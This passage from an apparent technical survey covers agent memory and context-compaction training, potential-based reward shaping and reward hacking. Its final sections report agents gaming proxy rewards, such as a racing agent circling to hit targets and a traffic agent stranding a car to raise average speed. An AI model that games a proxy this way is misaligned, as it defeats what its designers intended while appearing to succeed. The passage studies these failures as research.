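| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

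The score depended heavily on effort under the Standard harness but hardly at all under the Provider Adapter, where every run also cost less. On games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

Astra's notes under the Standard harness resemble a state a designer might have written. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the time and the player's position, load and direction. Others list the steps of an unfinished plan. The model scored 62.7% with these notes, so they could hold much of what it needed.

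### What the comparisons isolate

In both tests the model's weights and the games stayed the same, so the difference in score comes from the harness. The tests do not show which part of the harness was responsible, because OpenAI changed how it handled reasoning and old messages together and published no score for either change alone. It also set its limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters, though it says this makes little difference because the game grids use about one token per character.

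In ARC Prize's table, the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should be little private reasoning to retain. The gain at that setting probably comes mostly from how the harness handles the rest of the conversation.

A second difficulty is that OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction. Removing them takes away information and also puts the model in a situation it was not trained for, and the scores do not separate the two effects. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, because it uses these settings in its products and recommends them to customers. ARC Prize's later test, which used a different model and set of games, confirms that these features can make a large difference.

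Other evidence also suggests that models do best in familiar harnesses. In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran two models in four harnesses on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software-engineering tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna scored 44.3% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and between 10.6% and 22.1% in the other three. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 55.8% in Codex and 64.6% in two of the others. Harnesses differ in their tools as well as their memory, so these gaps do not measure the effect of memory alone.

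The same team devised a more controlled test, counterfactual replay, which keeps everything up to one decision fixed, edits only the context, and compares the model's resulting actions. This helps show whether the relevant information was missing, degraded, buried in other text or mixed with misleading information. The team used these diagnoses to rewrite a harness's rules for managing context. On held-out tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved by 3 to 5 percentage points on each of three benchmarks.

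An agent can perform well even when its older context is truncated. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that the best open-source entry by the end of June, The Duck, dropped its oldest messages because its developers wanted a lightweight harness that could keep playing indefinitely. The Duck also stored the game state in Python variables and wrote code to work with them, which may have preserved some of what the deleted messages contained. The second- and third-place entries kept a written "reflection memory", but they used a different model, so the ranking does not show which form of memory is better.

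### Summaries as actions

Compaction lets an agent continue past the limit of its context window, but everything it does afterwards depends on the summary. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, measured how much the summary matters by changing only the model that wrote it. The agent was always GLM-4.7-Flash, tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It solved 49.0% of tasks with the weakest summariser, 50.5% with its own summaries and 55.5% with the best summariser.

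Writing a summary is therefore an action with delayed consequences, and a developer can train it like any other action. Credit assignment is difficult, however. If an agent leaves a file path out of a summary and fails a hundred steps later because of it, the failure cannot be traced to the omission from the final result alone. Three training methods address this problem.

### Context-Folding: penalties for poor context management

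*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent decide when to condense its history, using two special actions. "Branch" opens a separate context for a subtask, such as searching a code library for one function. "Return" closes the branch, deletes its intermediate steps and adds a short report to the main thread. The agent therefore discards details when it finishes a subtask, whereas ordinary compaction happens whenever the context window fills up.

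The team started from GRPO, a common training method that samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Rewarding only success produced agents that solved more tasks but managed their context worse. On BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent answers hard questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, the average length of the main thread grew from 12,195 to 22,285 tokens, and the share of attempts that finished within the limit fell from 81% to 74%.

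The team's version, FoldGRPO, therefore adds penalties during the task:

- −1 for text in the main thread once the thread fills more than half the window, except in turns that open a branch
- −0.2 for text in a branch that strays from its assigned subtask, as judged by another language model
- −1 for a tool call that fails.

With these penalties, the main thread shrank to 7,752 tokens and 94% of attempts finished. The agent used a 36-billion-parameter model, with a window of 32,768 tokens and up to ten branches. It answered 62.0% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions and solved 58.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Training the same agent on success alone gave 56.7% and 56.4%. An agent that kept its whole history in a window ten times as long reached 54.0% and 57.4% after training, and one that summarised whenever its window was full reached 52.7% and 55.0%.

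The gains are clear on the search task and small on the software task. The penalties are also a form of intermediate reward, based on the team's view of good context management, which can be wrong for some tasks. The learned habit did carry over to longer problems here. When the team combined 50 questions into one, the agent opened an average of 32.6 branches, although it had never needed more than ten in training.

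### CompactionRL: one reward for actions and summaries

In CompactionRL, the agent writes a summary when its context window is nearly full, then continues from its instructions, the summary and usually the last two turns. The only reward is based on the final result of the task, and training applies it to the summaries as well as the actions. Li and colleagues reject a separate reward for good summaries because a hand-made measure of quality may miss details that later steps need.

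Compaction cuts the record of an attempt into segments, and training processes each segment separately. If each one simply ended with the final reward, a summary from early in the task would appear to have come just before success. CompactionRL corrects for this by multiplying the estimated advantage of everything in a segment by

(γλ)ᴺ

where N is the number of tokens that the agent wrote in later segments, and λ controls how quickly credit fades with distance. If γλ were 0.9999, a summary followed by 10,000 more tokens would keep 37% of the credit that it would otherwise get. The correction is approximate, because an exact calculation would have to pass information from later segments to earlier ones and would slow training down. CompactionRL also weights every token equally, so an attempt doesn't count for more just because it was cut into more pieces.

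The team tested the agents on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks involve typing commands in a terminal. All the results in this table come from runs that allowed up to three compactions.

| Training of GLM-4.5-Air | SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Without compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% |
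| CompactionRL, summaries not trained | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |
| CompactionRL without the credit correction | 63.0% | 22.5% |

With 200 tasks, a success rate near 66% has a sampling error of about 3 points, so the smaller gaps on SWE-bench Verified are weak evidence on their own. But the full method scored highest on both benchmarks, and also with the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash. The summaries grew longer and more detailed when training included them, and shorter when it left them out.

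The benefit remained when the comparison agent had a longer window. Li and colleagues trained another agent with a window of 160,000 tokens and no compaction, which solved 64.0% of the software tasks. CompactionRL reached 66.4% with half the window and up to three compactions. However, the CompactionRL agent solved only 61.8% when given the long window and no compaction. With GLM-4.7-Flash, an agent trained without compaction fell from 52.5% to 48.2% when compaction was switched on. Agents seem to learn to work with a particular kind of memory, which is also a reason to be cautious about the ARC-AGI-3 comparisons.

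### RECAP: preserving what the agent would have done

*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a signal that measures the quality of each summary more directly. During training, the full history is still available after a compaction, so the same model can process the agent's next steps twice, once with the full history and once with the summary. If the summary has kept what matters, the model should give each next token a similar probability both times.

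RECAP measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. It adds this up over every token that the agent writes until the next compaction or the end of the task:

D = Σ KL( π(· | summary, later steps) ‖ π(· | full history, later steps) )

Suppose an agent has to open one of two files. With the full history it would open the first with probability 0.8, but with the summary only with probability 0.2. The divergence for this choice is

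0.2 ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.83

The total D gives two training signals. The summary receives −D as a reward, so the model learns to write summaries that change its behaviour less. Each later token receives its own signal, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the full history to its probability with the summary. In the example, opening the first file gets ln 4, or about +1.4, and opening the second gets −1.4. This trains the agent to act on a summary as it would have acted on the full record. Both signals are added to the usual reward for success, and neither requires extra attempts at the task.

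Jiang and colleagues tested RECAP on the small model Qwen3.5-4B with a window of 32,000 tokens. With RECAP, the model answered 62.8% of BrowseComp-Plus questions and solved 51.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 58.2% and 46.8% for training on success alone. An agent with a window four times as long and no compaction reached 63.8% and 55.5%. RECAP's lead was larger when the team halved the window, which forced the agent to compact more often. On BrowseComp-Plus, RECAP's scores had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across runs, so the size of the gain there is uncertain.

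The two signals worked best together. Rewarding the summary alone lowered the BrowseComp-Plus result to 56.7% and produced much longer summaries. Training only the later actions gave 60.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, either signal alone added about a point or less, and the two together added 4.3 points.

A summary can preserve an agent's behaviour without being sufficient. Suppose the hospital robot has its full history but has not yet learned that the extinguisher matters. It behaves the same whether or not a summary mentions the extinguisher, so D gives no reason to include it. RECAP can therefore train an agent to keep the information it already uses, but the agent still has to learn from the reward for success what else would be useful.

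### Describing the present instead of the past

Even a good summary of the past can leave the agent with inferences to make. Suppose the hospital robot's notes record that a door was locked at 9:00 and that a porter walked through it at 9:30. To act on the notes, the robot has to infer that the door is probably unlocked now. If it repeats this inference at every step, it may sometimes get it wrong.

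Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, have the agent write down its estimate of the present world and update it after every step. Their system, PoS, is an informal version of the belief state in a POMDP. It does not calculate a probability for every possible world. It keeps four things in text:

- the relevant objects, their current condition and how they are related, with a level of confidence and the supporting evidence
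- the goal
- what the agent still needs to find out
- what the agent still needs to change.

At each step, PoS selects one unresolved item and chooses an action to address it. The agent then drafts an updated estimate. The language model separately checks the draft for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for claims that the observations do not support. The agent revises the draft before using it.

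PoS also monitors whether the agent is getting anywhere. Over a window of recent steps, it computes

H = 1 − P · max(S, R)

where P is the share of unresolved items that have remained open throughout, S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the estimated world returns to an earlier condition. PoS calculates P separately for things to find out and things to change, and uses whichever gives the lower H. If every item is still open and four steps in five brought no progress, H is at most 0.2. When H falls below a threshold, PoS restricts the next action according to the kind of trouble. An agent that is going in circles must break the cycle, and one that lacks information must look for new evidence.

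Luo and colleagues tested PoS on four benchmarks without training the models further. ALFWorld and LOCA-Bench require the agent to carry out tasks. RCA-100 requires it to diagnose faults in computer systems, and ClinDiag requires it to diagnose patients. The table gives success rates with the model Qwen3.7-Plus.

| Method | ALFWorld | LOCA-Bench | RCA-100 | ClinDiag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 62.7% | 43.6% | 24.3% | 38.9% |
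| Best rival method on each benchmark | 72.4% | 52.6% | 28.2% | 41.9% |
| PoS | 88.8% | 56.4% | 38.8% | 45.0% |
| PoS without consistency checks | 73.9% | 44.6% | 31.1% | 44.5% |
| PoS without diagnosis and recovery | 73.1% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 42.4% |

PoS also scored highest on every benchmark with two other models, although some gains were small. With GLM-5.3, for example, it raised the ALFWorld score from 93.3% with the full history to 97.0%.

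The last two rows suggest that writing down a belief accounts for only part of the improvement. Without consistency checks, PoS is barely better than the full history on LOCA-Bench and worse than the best competing method. An error in a written belief can mislead the agent at every later step, because the agent acts on the belief instead of the original evidence. Checks matter much less on ClinDiag, where removing them lowers the score by half a point.

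Rival methods that shorten or reorganise the history did not reliably beat the full history either. One of them, PACE, scored 17.3% on LOCA-Bench with Qwen3.7-Plus, compared with 43.6% for the full history. Compressing the history became more useful as the tasks grew. When Luo and colleagues lengthened the descriptions in LOCA-Bench from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, most methods' scores fell. PoS's scores stayed broadly stable from 96,000 tokens upwards, and at 256,000 it led the best rival by 11 to 16 points, depending on the model.

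On RCA-100, PoS used 1.8 million tokens per case, about five times as many as the agent with the full history. The part of the system that chooses actions used 21% fewer tokens than before, and nearly all the rest went to updating and checking the belief. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation. A fairer test would give the agent with the full history the same number of tokens, for instance by letting it attempt each diagnosis five times and take a vote.

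## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the best policy

A reward that depends only on the final result is often the most faithful to the designer's goal, because it does not favour one route to that result over another. But it is hard to learn from. If a task requires 20 correct choices in a row and an untrained agent gets each one right half the time, the agent succeeds about once in a million attempts. Every other attempt earns 0, whether the agent went wrong at the first choice or the last.

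Engineers call such a reward sparse. A dense reward arrives at many steps, for example whenever the agent makes progress. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to guide learning, but it can change which policy is best.

### A bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

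Suppose the goal is 100 metres away, the agent gets a bonus of 1 for each metre it moves closer, and each lap takes the bicycle from 100 to 60 metres from the goal and back. The agent earns 40 on the way in and loses nothing on the way out. It earns 400 from ten laps, but only 100 in bonuses from riding straight to the goal.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a row of four positions that has a goal at the end. The last step into the goal earns 100, and every other step earns −1. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each earlier step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn (3 − 1) − 1 = 1. Without discounting, the agent can therefore always earn more by repeating this loop once more before entering the goal.

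### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, traced well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular form. In their method, the designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising each state is, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′.

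For the bicycle, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal in metres, with γ = 1. On each lap, the agent now gains 40 in bonuses while riding toward the goal and loses 40 while riding away, so the bonuses sum to zero. In Klassen's row, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward followed by a step back gives a total reward of (3 − 1) + (−3 − 1) = −2, the same as without the bonuses.

The same cancellation proves the general result. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

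[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs. If Φ(end) = 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and nothing the agent does can affect it. For every policy π, the value with the bonuses is therefore

V′π(s) = Vπ(s) − Φ(s)

Every policy's return from a given state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This also holds in an endless task with γ < 1 and bounded potentials, because γᵀΦ shrinks to zero as T grows.

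The factor γ in F is easy to forget. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent moves from a potential of 3 to a potential of 6 and back. Without the factor, the bonuses add up to 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3 per loop, so the agent again gains by circling. With the factor, they add up to −0.57. The loop also delays the later bonuses by two steps, so those add up to −2.43 instead of −3. The total is therefore −3, the same as if the agent had not made the loop.

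The 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of change can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer makes further assumptions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) applies this to rewards that language models write. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone prevents endless loops but can still change which route the agent prefers. A bonus at every step can favour longer episodes.

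### Endings, updates and hidden variables

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in episodes of finite length, the potential of every terminal state must be zero. Suppose one terminal state gives a reward of 1 and has a potential of 0, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 2. If the start state has a potential of 0 and there is no discounting, the shaped returns are 1 and 2, so the agent chooses the one with no reward. When γ = 1, giving all terminal states the same potential is enough to keep the best policy unchanged.

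If a deadline is part of the task, the potential must drop to zero at the deadline. If the time limit exists only in training and the algorithm bootstraps from the last state, the potential doesn't need to drop, because the estimate V′(s′) already includes −Φ(s′).

The potential may also change during training. The same paper keeps improving its potential as the agent learns, relying on a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds. *Length Value Model* (2026) instead recommends a fixed potential, because the standard guarantee does not directly cover one that changes along with the policy. If the potential does change, each bonus must subtract the value the state had when the agent entered it. If that value was 3 and the estimate has since risen to 5, subtracting 5 would leave a loss of 2 that never cancels out.

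According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), researchers in 2015 found a way to convert any Markov reward into a more elaborate potential, defined over states, actions and time. A later study showed that this conversion can alter the optimal policy and proposed reducing the bonuses to zero by the end of training.

A potential can also depend on variables that the agent cannot observe. The sum still telescopes, so the ranking of policies by average return does not change, but the agent may learn little from the bonus. For example, the potential for the hospital robot at its two identical junctions could be 1 in the corridor that leads to the correct ward and 0 elsewhere. If the robot acts on the current image alone, it gets the bonus half the time whether it turns left or right, so the bonus does not help it choose.

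If the robot's agent state includes its past rewards, it can tell from the bonus whether it has just turned the right way, and it can learn to turn back when no bonus arrives. That policy fails after deployment if the bonuses stop. A designer who bases the potential on hidden variables should therefore keep the bonus out of the agent's inputs.

### The ideal potential

Klassen points out that if Φ equals the optimal value function V⋆, the best achievable value with shaping is zero in every state. In the earlier column of three cells, worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1 from top to bottom, with γ = 0.9, moving down from the middle cell earns a bonus of 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and moving up earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.17. An agent that considers only the immediate reward now makes the right choice, because the potential already accounts for future rewards.

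To write down this potential, however, the designer would have to solve the task first. In practice, a potential is a guess at V⋆. Ng and colleagues tried this in a grid where each step costs 1 and moves go in the intended direction 80% of the time. They estimated the value of a cell as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before reaching the goal, and their estimate was

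Φ(s) = −t · (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. The state had to include n, so the same record of task progress served both the policy and the potential.

A poor guess cannot change the best policy, but it can slow learning by sending the agent the wrong way at first. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts with the potential added to its action values. Shaping therefore acts like a starting estimate that the learner later corrects from experience.

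How much shaping helps also depends on the other initial value estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective without changing the preferences it encodes. At γ = 0.99, lowering the potential of every non-terminal state by 10 adds 0.1 to the bonus for each step between them. A neural network's initial values are hard to set directly, so shifting the potential is a convenient substitute.

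### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Berner and colleagues rewarded OpenAI Five for intermediate events as well as for winning. Such rewards leave the best policy unchanged only if they amount to changes in a potential function over states. The return can therefore rise without the agent getting better at winning, so that improvement has to be measured by the win rate.

A designer can keep a faithful but sparse reward if the agent has another source of guidance. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft II system, learned mainly from wins and losses, and much of its guidance came from human games. Its policy received a summary of a strategy from human play, such as the order in which to construct buildings. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* names discovering new strategies as one of the game's main challenges and describes a self-imitation method that moves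 the policy towards the play in games with better-than-average reward.

### Outcome-only rewards for language-model agents

Language-model agents often train on extremely sparse rewards. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a setup in which the agent gets a single reward when the interaction ends. That reward is assigned to the last token the agent wrote, and every earlier token is assigned zero.

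GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and gives every turn of an attempt the same credit. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time and makes eight attempts per task, all eight fail 92% of the time, and the agent learns nothing from them. When one attempt succeeds, GRPO penalizes the actions in a failed attempt that completed half the task as much as those in one that completed none of it.

Developers add turn-level or process rewards, which score individual steps. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) combines an outcome reward with a reward of 1 for each tool call that matches a reference answer exactly, including every parameter. This gives frequent feedback, but an equally valid call that differs from the reference does not receive this reward, so the added reward can change which policy is best.

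### Progress measured by the task's own checks

ProCredit, the method that Ma and colleagues tested on simulated phone apps, measures progress as the fraction Φ of the task's acceptance checks that pass. After each turn, the agent earns

rₜ = c(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with c = 0.5

and a further 1 at the end if the task is complete. Suppose the agent must move a wake-up alarm and switch off two others. An attempt that only reads the list scores 0, one that misses a single alarm scores 0.33, and a complete one scores 1.5. An outcome-only reward would score the first two attempts equally.

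ProCredit also compares turns by the reward still to come. In the attempt that misses one alarm, the turn that moves the wake-up alarm gets more credit than the final turn, in which the agent wrongly declares the task complete.

The team trained models of three sizes on 90 tasks, with three runs per method, and tested them on 168 standard tasks and 417 harder ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

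| Method | 4B, standard | 9B, standard | 35B, standard | 4B, harder | 9B, harder | 35B, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 46.5 | 60.8 | 66.7 |
| Best outcome-only method in each column | 67.5 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 49.1 | 63.1 | 66.7 |
| GRPO with final progress added | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 47.8 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 53.0 | 63.9 | 68.1 |

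ProCredit scored highest in every column, but its lead over the best outcome-only method was clearly larger for the smallest model. For that model, the lead on the standard tasks was 4 points, which is uncertain because the outcome-only method's results had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across runs. Larger models less often fail every attempt in a group, so progress rewards have less information to add. Adding final progress to an attempt's score did not reliably help, so the gain seems to come from crediting the turn in which progress occurs.

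ProCredit resembles potential-based shaping but by design breaks the rule that the final potential must be zero, so a failed attempt keeps credit for the checks it passed. If the final potential were zero, all failed attempts from the same start would again have the same total, and the agent could learn nothing from comparing their totals. ProCredit therefore gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

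Ma and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. If some policy can complete the task every time, the best policies are the same with and without progress rewards. The ranking of imperfect policies can still change, which matters whenever training stops short of the best policy. For example, a policy that completes the task 20% of the time and otherwise passes no checks averages 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, while one that never completes it but always passes 80% of the checks averages 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

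### Progress measured by the correct answer

A search agent leaves few changes in its environment to check. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, instead measure whether each tool call makes the correct answer easier to predict. A frozen copy of the initial model computes the average log-probability ℓ of the correct answer's tokens, given everything the agent has found. With d = −ℓ + 0.1 as the remaining gap, the credit for a tool call is

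δ = log(d before / d after)

Reducing d from 0.4 to 0.2 earns 0.69, while reducing it from 5.2 to 5.0 earns only 0.04.

The team trained two models on synthetic search questions, allowing up to 60 tool calls per attempt, and changed only how the training method assigned credit.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | Average of four benchmarks, 4B | Average of four benchmarks, 30B |
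|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 8.4% | 13.4% | 16.7% |
| GRPO, outcome only | 30.0% | 36.4% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| TRACE | 35.6% | 42.6% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

The credits for single tool calls telescope, so an agent cannot raise their total by adding useless searches. But a search may only list links, and the evidence may appear when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore averages the credit for each call with that of the next two, giving later calls less weight. This average no longer telescopes exactly. TRACE also adds some of the outcome reward to the last few calls.

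The intermediate reward needed careful tuning. The smaller model scored 30.0% on BrowseComp-Plus without the look-ahead credit and 28.9% with the longest look-ahead. These comparisons use single training runs, so small differences may be noise.

*TACO* (2026), another method for agents that use tools, also defines its process reward as a difference in potentials. It presents this as a soundness argument but does not claim a guarantee for the whole method, partly because GRPO normalises the rewards before using them.

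### How normalisation can magnify a small bonus

Even a bonus with a tiny total can ruin training. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, had agents predict their next observation and rewarded each change in accuracy:

rₜ = λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with λ = 0.1

Here Φ is the accuracy of the prediction, between 0 and 1. The bonuses in an episode total at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing a task in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Yet all eleven runs that kept this bonus under GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. In ALFWorld, prediction accuracy approached 100% while task success fell to about zero.

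GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. When every attempt in a group fails, the bonus can be the main remaining difference between them. If sᵢ is an attempt's total change in accuracy, s̄ the group's average and σ its standard deviation, the credit becomes

(λsᵢ − λs̄)/(λσ) = (sᵢ − s̄)/σ

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, so bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 become credits of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do bonuses a tenth as large. Wang confirmed this with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and training collapsed each time. Gradually reducing λ did not prevent the collapse. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to the level of agents without the bonus, but no version of the bonus measurably improved on its baseline in ALFWorld or in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

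Ng and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this reward, because the potential depends on the agent's own predictions. An agent can raise the potential by staying where nothing surprising happens, the "dark room" in Wang's title.

The same cancellation occurs in one part of ProCredit's credit. In a group where every attempt fails, standardising the total scores removes c, so even a small progress reward has a large effect. But the agent can then earn more only by changing the environment so that more of the task's checks pass.

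## When the reward measures something other than the objective

A badly designed bonus can mislead an agent even if the reward for the final result is right. Sometimes the main reward is also a proxy, and the agent can collect a great deal of it without achieving the objective. Researchers call this reward hacking. A better state representation does not prevent it, just as it would not solve the problem with the hospital robot that earned reward for each metre it travelled.

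### A boat race without a finish

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, most players try to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But they score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the company used the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that a high score would reflect finishing the race.

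The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets over and over, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

Suppose finishing the course earns 1,000 points and circling earns 1,200. Adding the boat's race position to the agent's input would not change either total, so finishing still could not be the best policy. If the reward were for winning, race position would be a useful input, as the scores are in Pig.

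DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, like the bonus that led the bicycle agent to ride in circles. But the score also came from the targets, so removing them would not have left a reward for racing.

The score was a reasonable measure of how well people raced, because a person who follows the course hits targets on the way. It became a bad measure when a training algorithm tried ways of driving that no person would.

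### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a policy can improve by the proxy and get worse by the objective. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the true reward, which expresses the objective, and J₂ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

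J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here the proxy favours π and the objective favours π′. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may treat two policies as equal when the objective ranks one above the other, but it never reverses their order. A proxy that gives every policy the same value is also unhackable, but it is trivial because it provides no learning signal.

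The example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. The table compares three policies under the true reward and two simpler proxies.

| Rooms the robot cleans | True reward | Proxy: attic and bedroom count | Proxy: only the attic counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

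The attic-only proxy is hackable because it assigns a higher value to the first policy than to the second, which cleans more rooms. The two-room proxy assigns those two policies the same value and ranks the third above both, so it never reverses the true order.

The two-room proxy is no longer safe if the robot can randomise. Suppose the robot cleans all three rooms one day in four and only the attic on other days. It averages 1.25 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen every day scores 1 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy reward.

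Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. They prove that when all policies are allowed, including random ones, and both rewards are non-trivial, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

The proof is short for policies that can use the whole history. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. An agent can mix these two policies by tossing a biased coin at the start, following the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's value under each reward rises continuously from the lowest to the highest. Any other policy therefore has the same true value as the mixture with some λ = α, and the same proxy value as the mixture with some λ = β. If α and β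 differ, the mixture with λ halfway between them is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other. An unhackable pair must therefore have α = β for every policy, so both rewards rank policies the same way.

Among mixtures of the table's three policies, the policy of cleaning the bedroom and kitchen has α = ½ and β = 0. The policy of the robot that cleans everything one day in four is the mixture halfway between.

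Considering only policies that score nearly the maximum by the proxy does not help, nor does considering only nearly deterministic policies. Both sets still contain a continuous range of policies, and the general theorem applies to any such set.

With a finite list of policies, a useful but imperfect proxy can exist, as the table shows. Skalse and colleagues claimed that one always exists if the list contains two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the claim by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts are the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. If they all lie on one line, every non-trivial reward ranks the policies by their order along it, in one direction or the other, so no proxy can value some policies equally while still distinguishing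 the others. The same paper finds a similar impossibility for agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world, where even a finite list of policies offers no general guarantee.

These are worst-case results. A pair is hackable if a reversal exists anywhere, even if training may never find it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, since it counts even reversals that involve very improbable behaviour. In their example, a dishwashing reward would undervalue solving climate change, but an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do that.

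### More capable agents and worse results

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) examined how often training finds a harmful reversal. They built nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, then scored the agents on the true reward.

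Optimising the proxy led to a low true reward in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward fell sharply once the agent's neural network grew past a certain size.

In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a highway from a ramp. The objective was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with smaller networks let their car merge, which slowed the other cars a little, while agents with larger networks kept it stopped on the ramp. If 19 cars drive at 100 km/h and one stands still, the average speed is 95 km/h. If all 20 drive at 90 km/h so that the last one can merge, the average is 90 km/h. The proxy is therefore higher when one car is stranded, even though that car never finishes its commute.

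Pan and colleagues also varied how much the agent could observe. In the epidemic task, the proxy reward left out the political cost of restrictions, and more random testing gave the agent more accurate information about infections. With more testing, the agent earned about the same proxy reward and a slightly lower true reward. This shows that a more informative agent state can make the results of a faulty reward worse.

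Greater capability was not always harmful. In a version of Riverraid that rewarded survival and penalised shooting, larger networks also tended to earn more points by the game's own score. The networks were tiny by current standards, so little can be inferred about today's systems from the sizes at which behaviour changed. The abruptness of the change matters more in practice, because an engineer who tests a small agent may see the proxy and the objective rise together and have no warning of what a larger agent will do.

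### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

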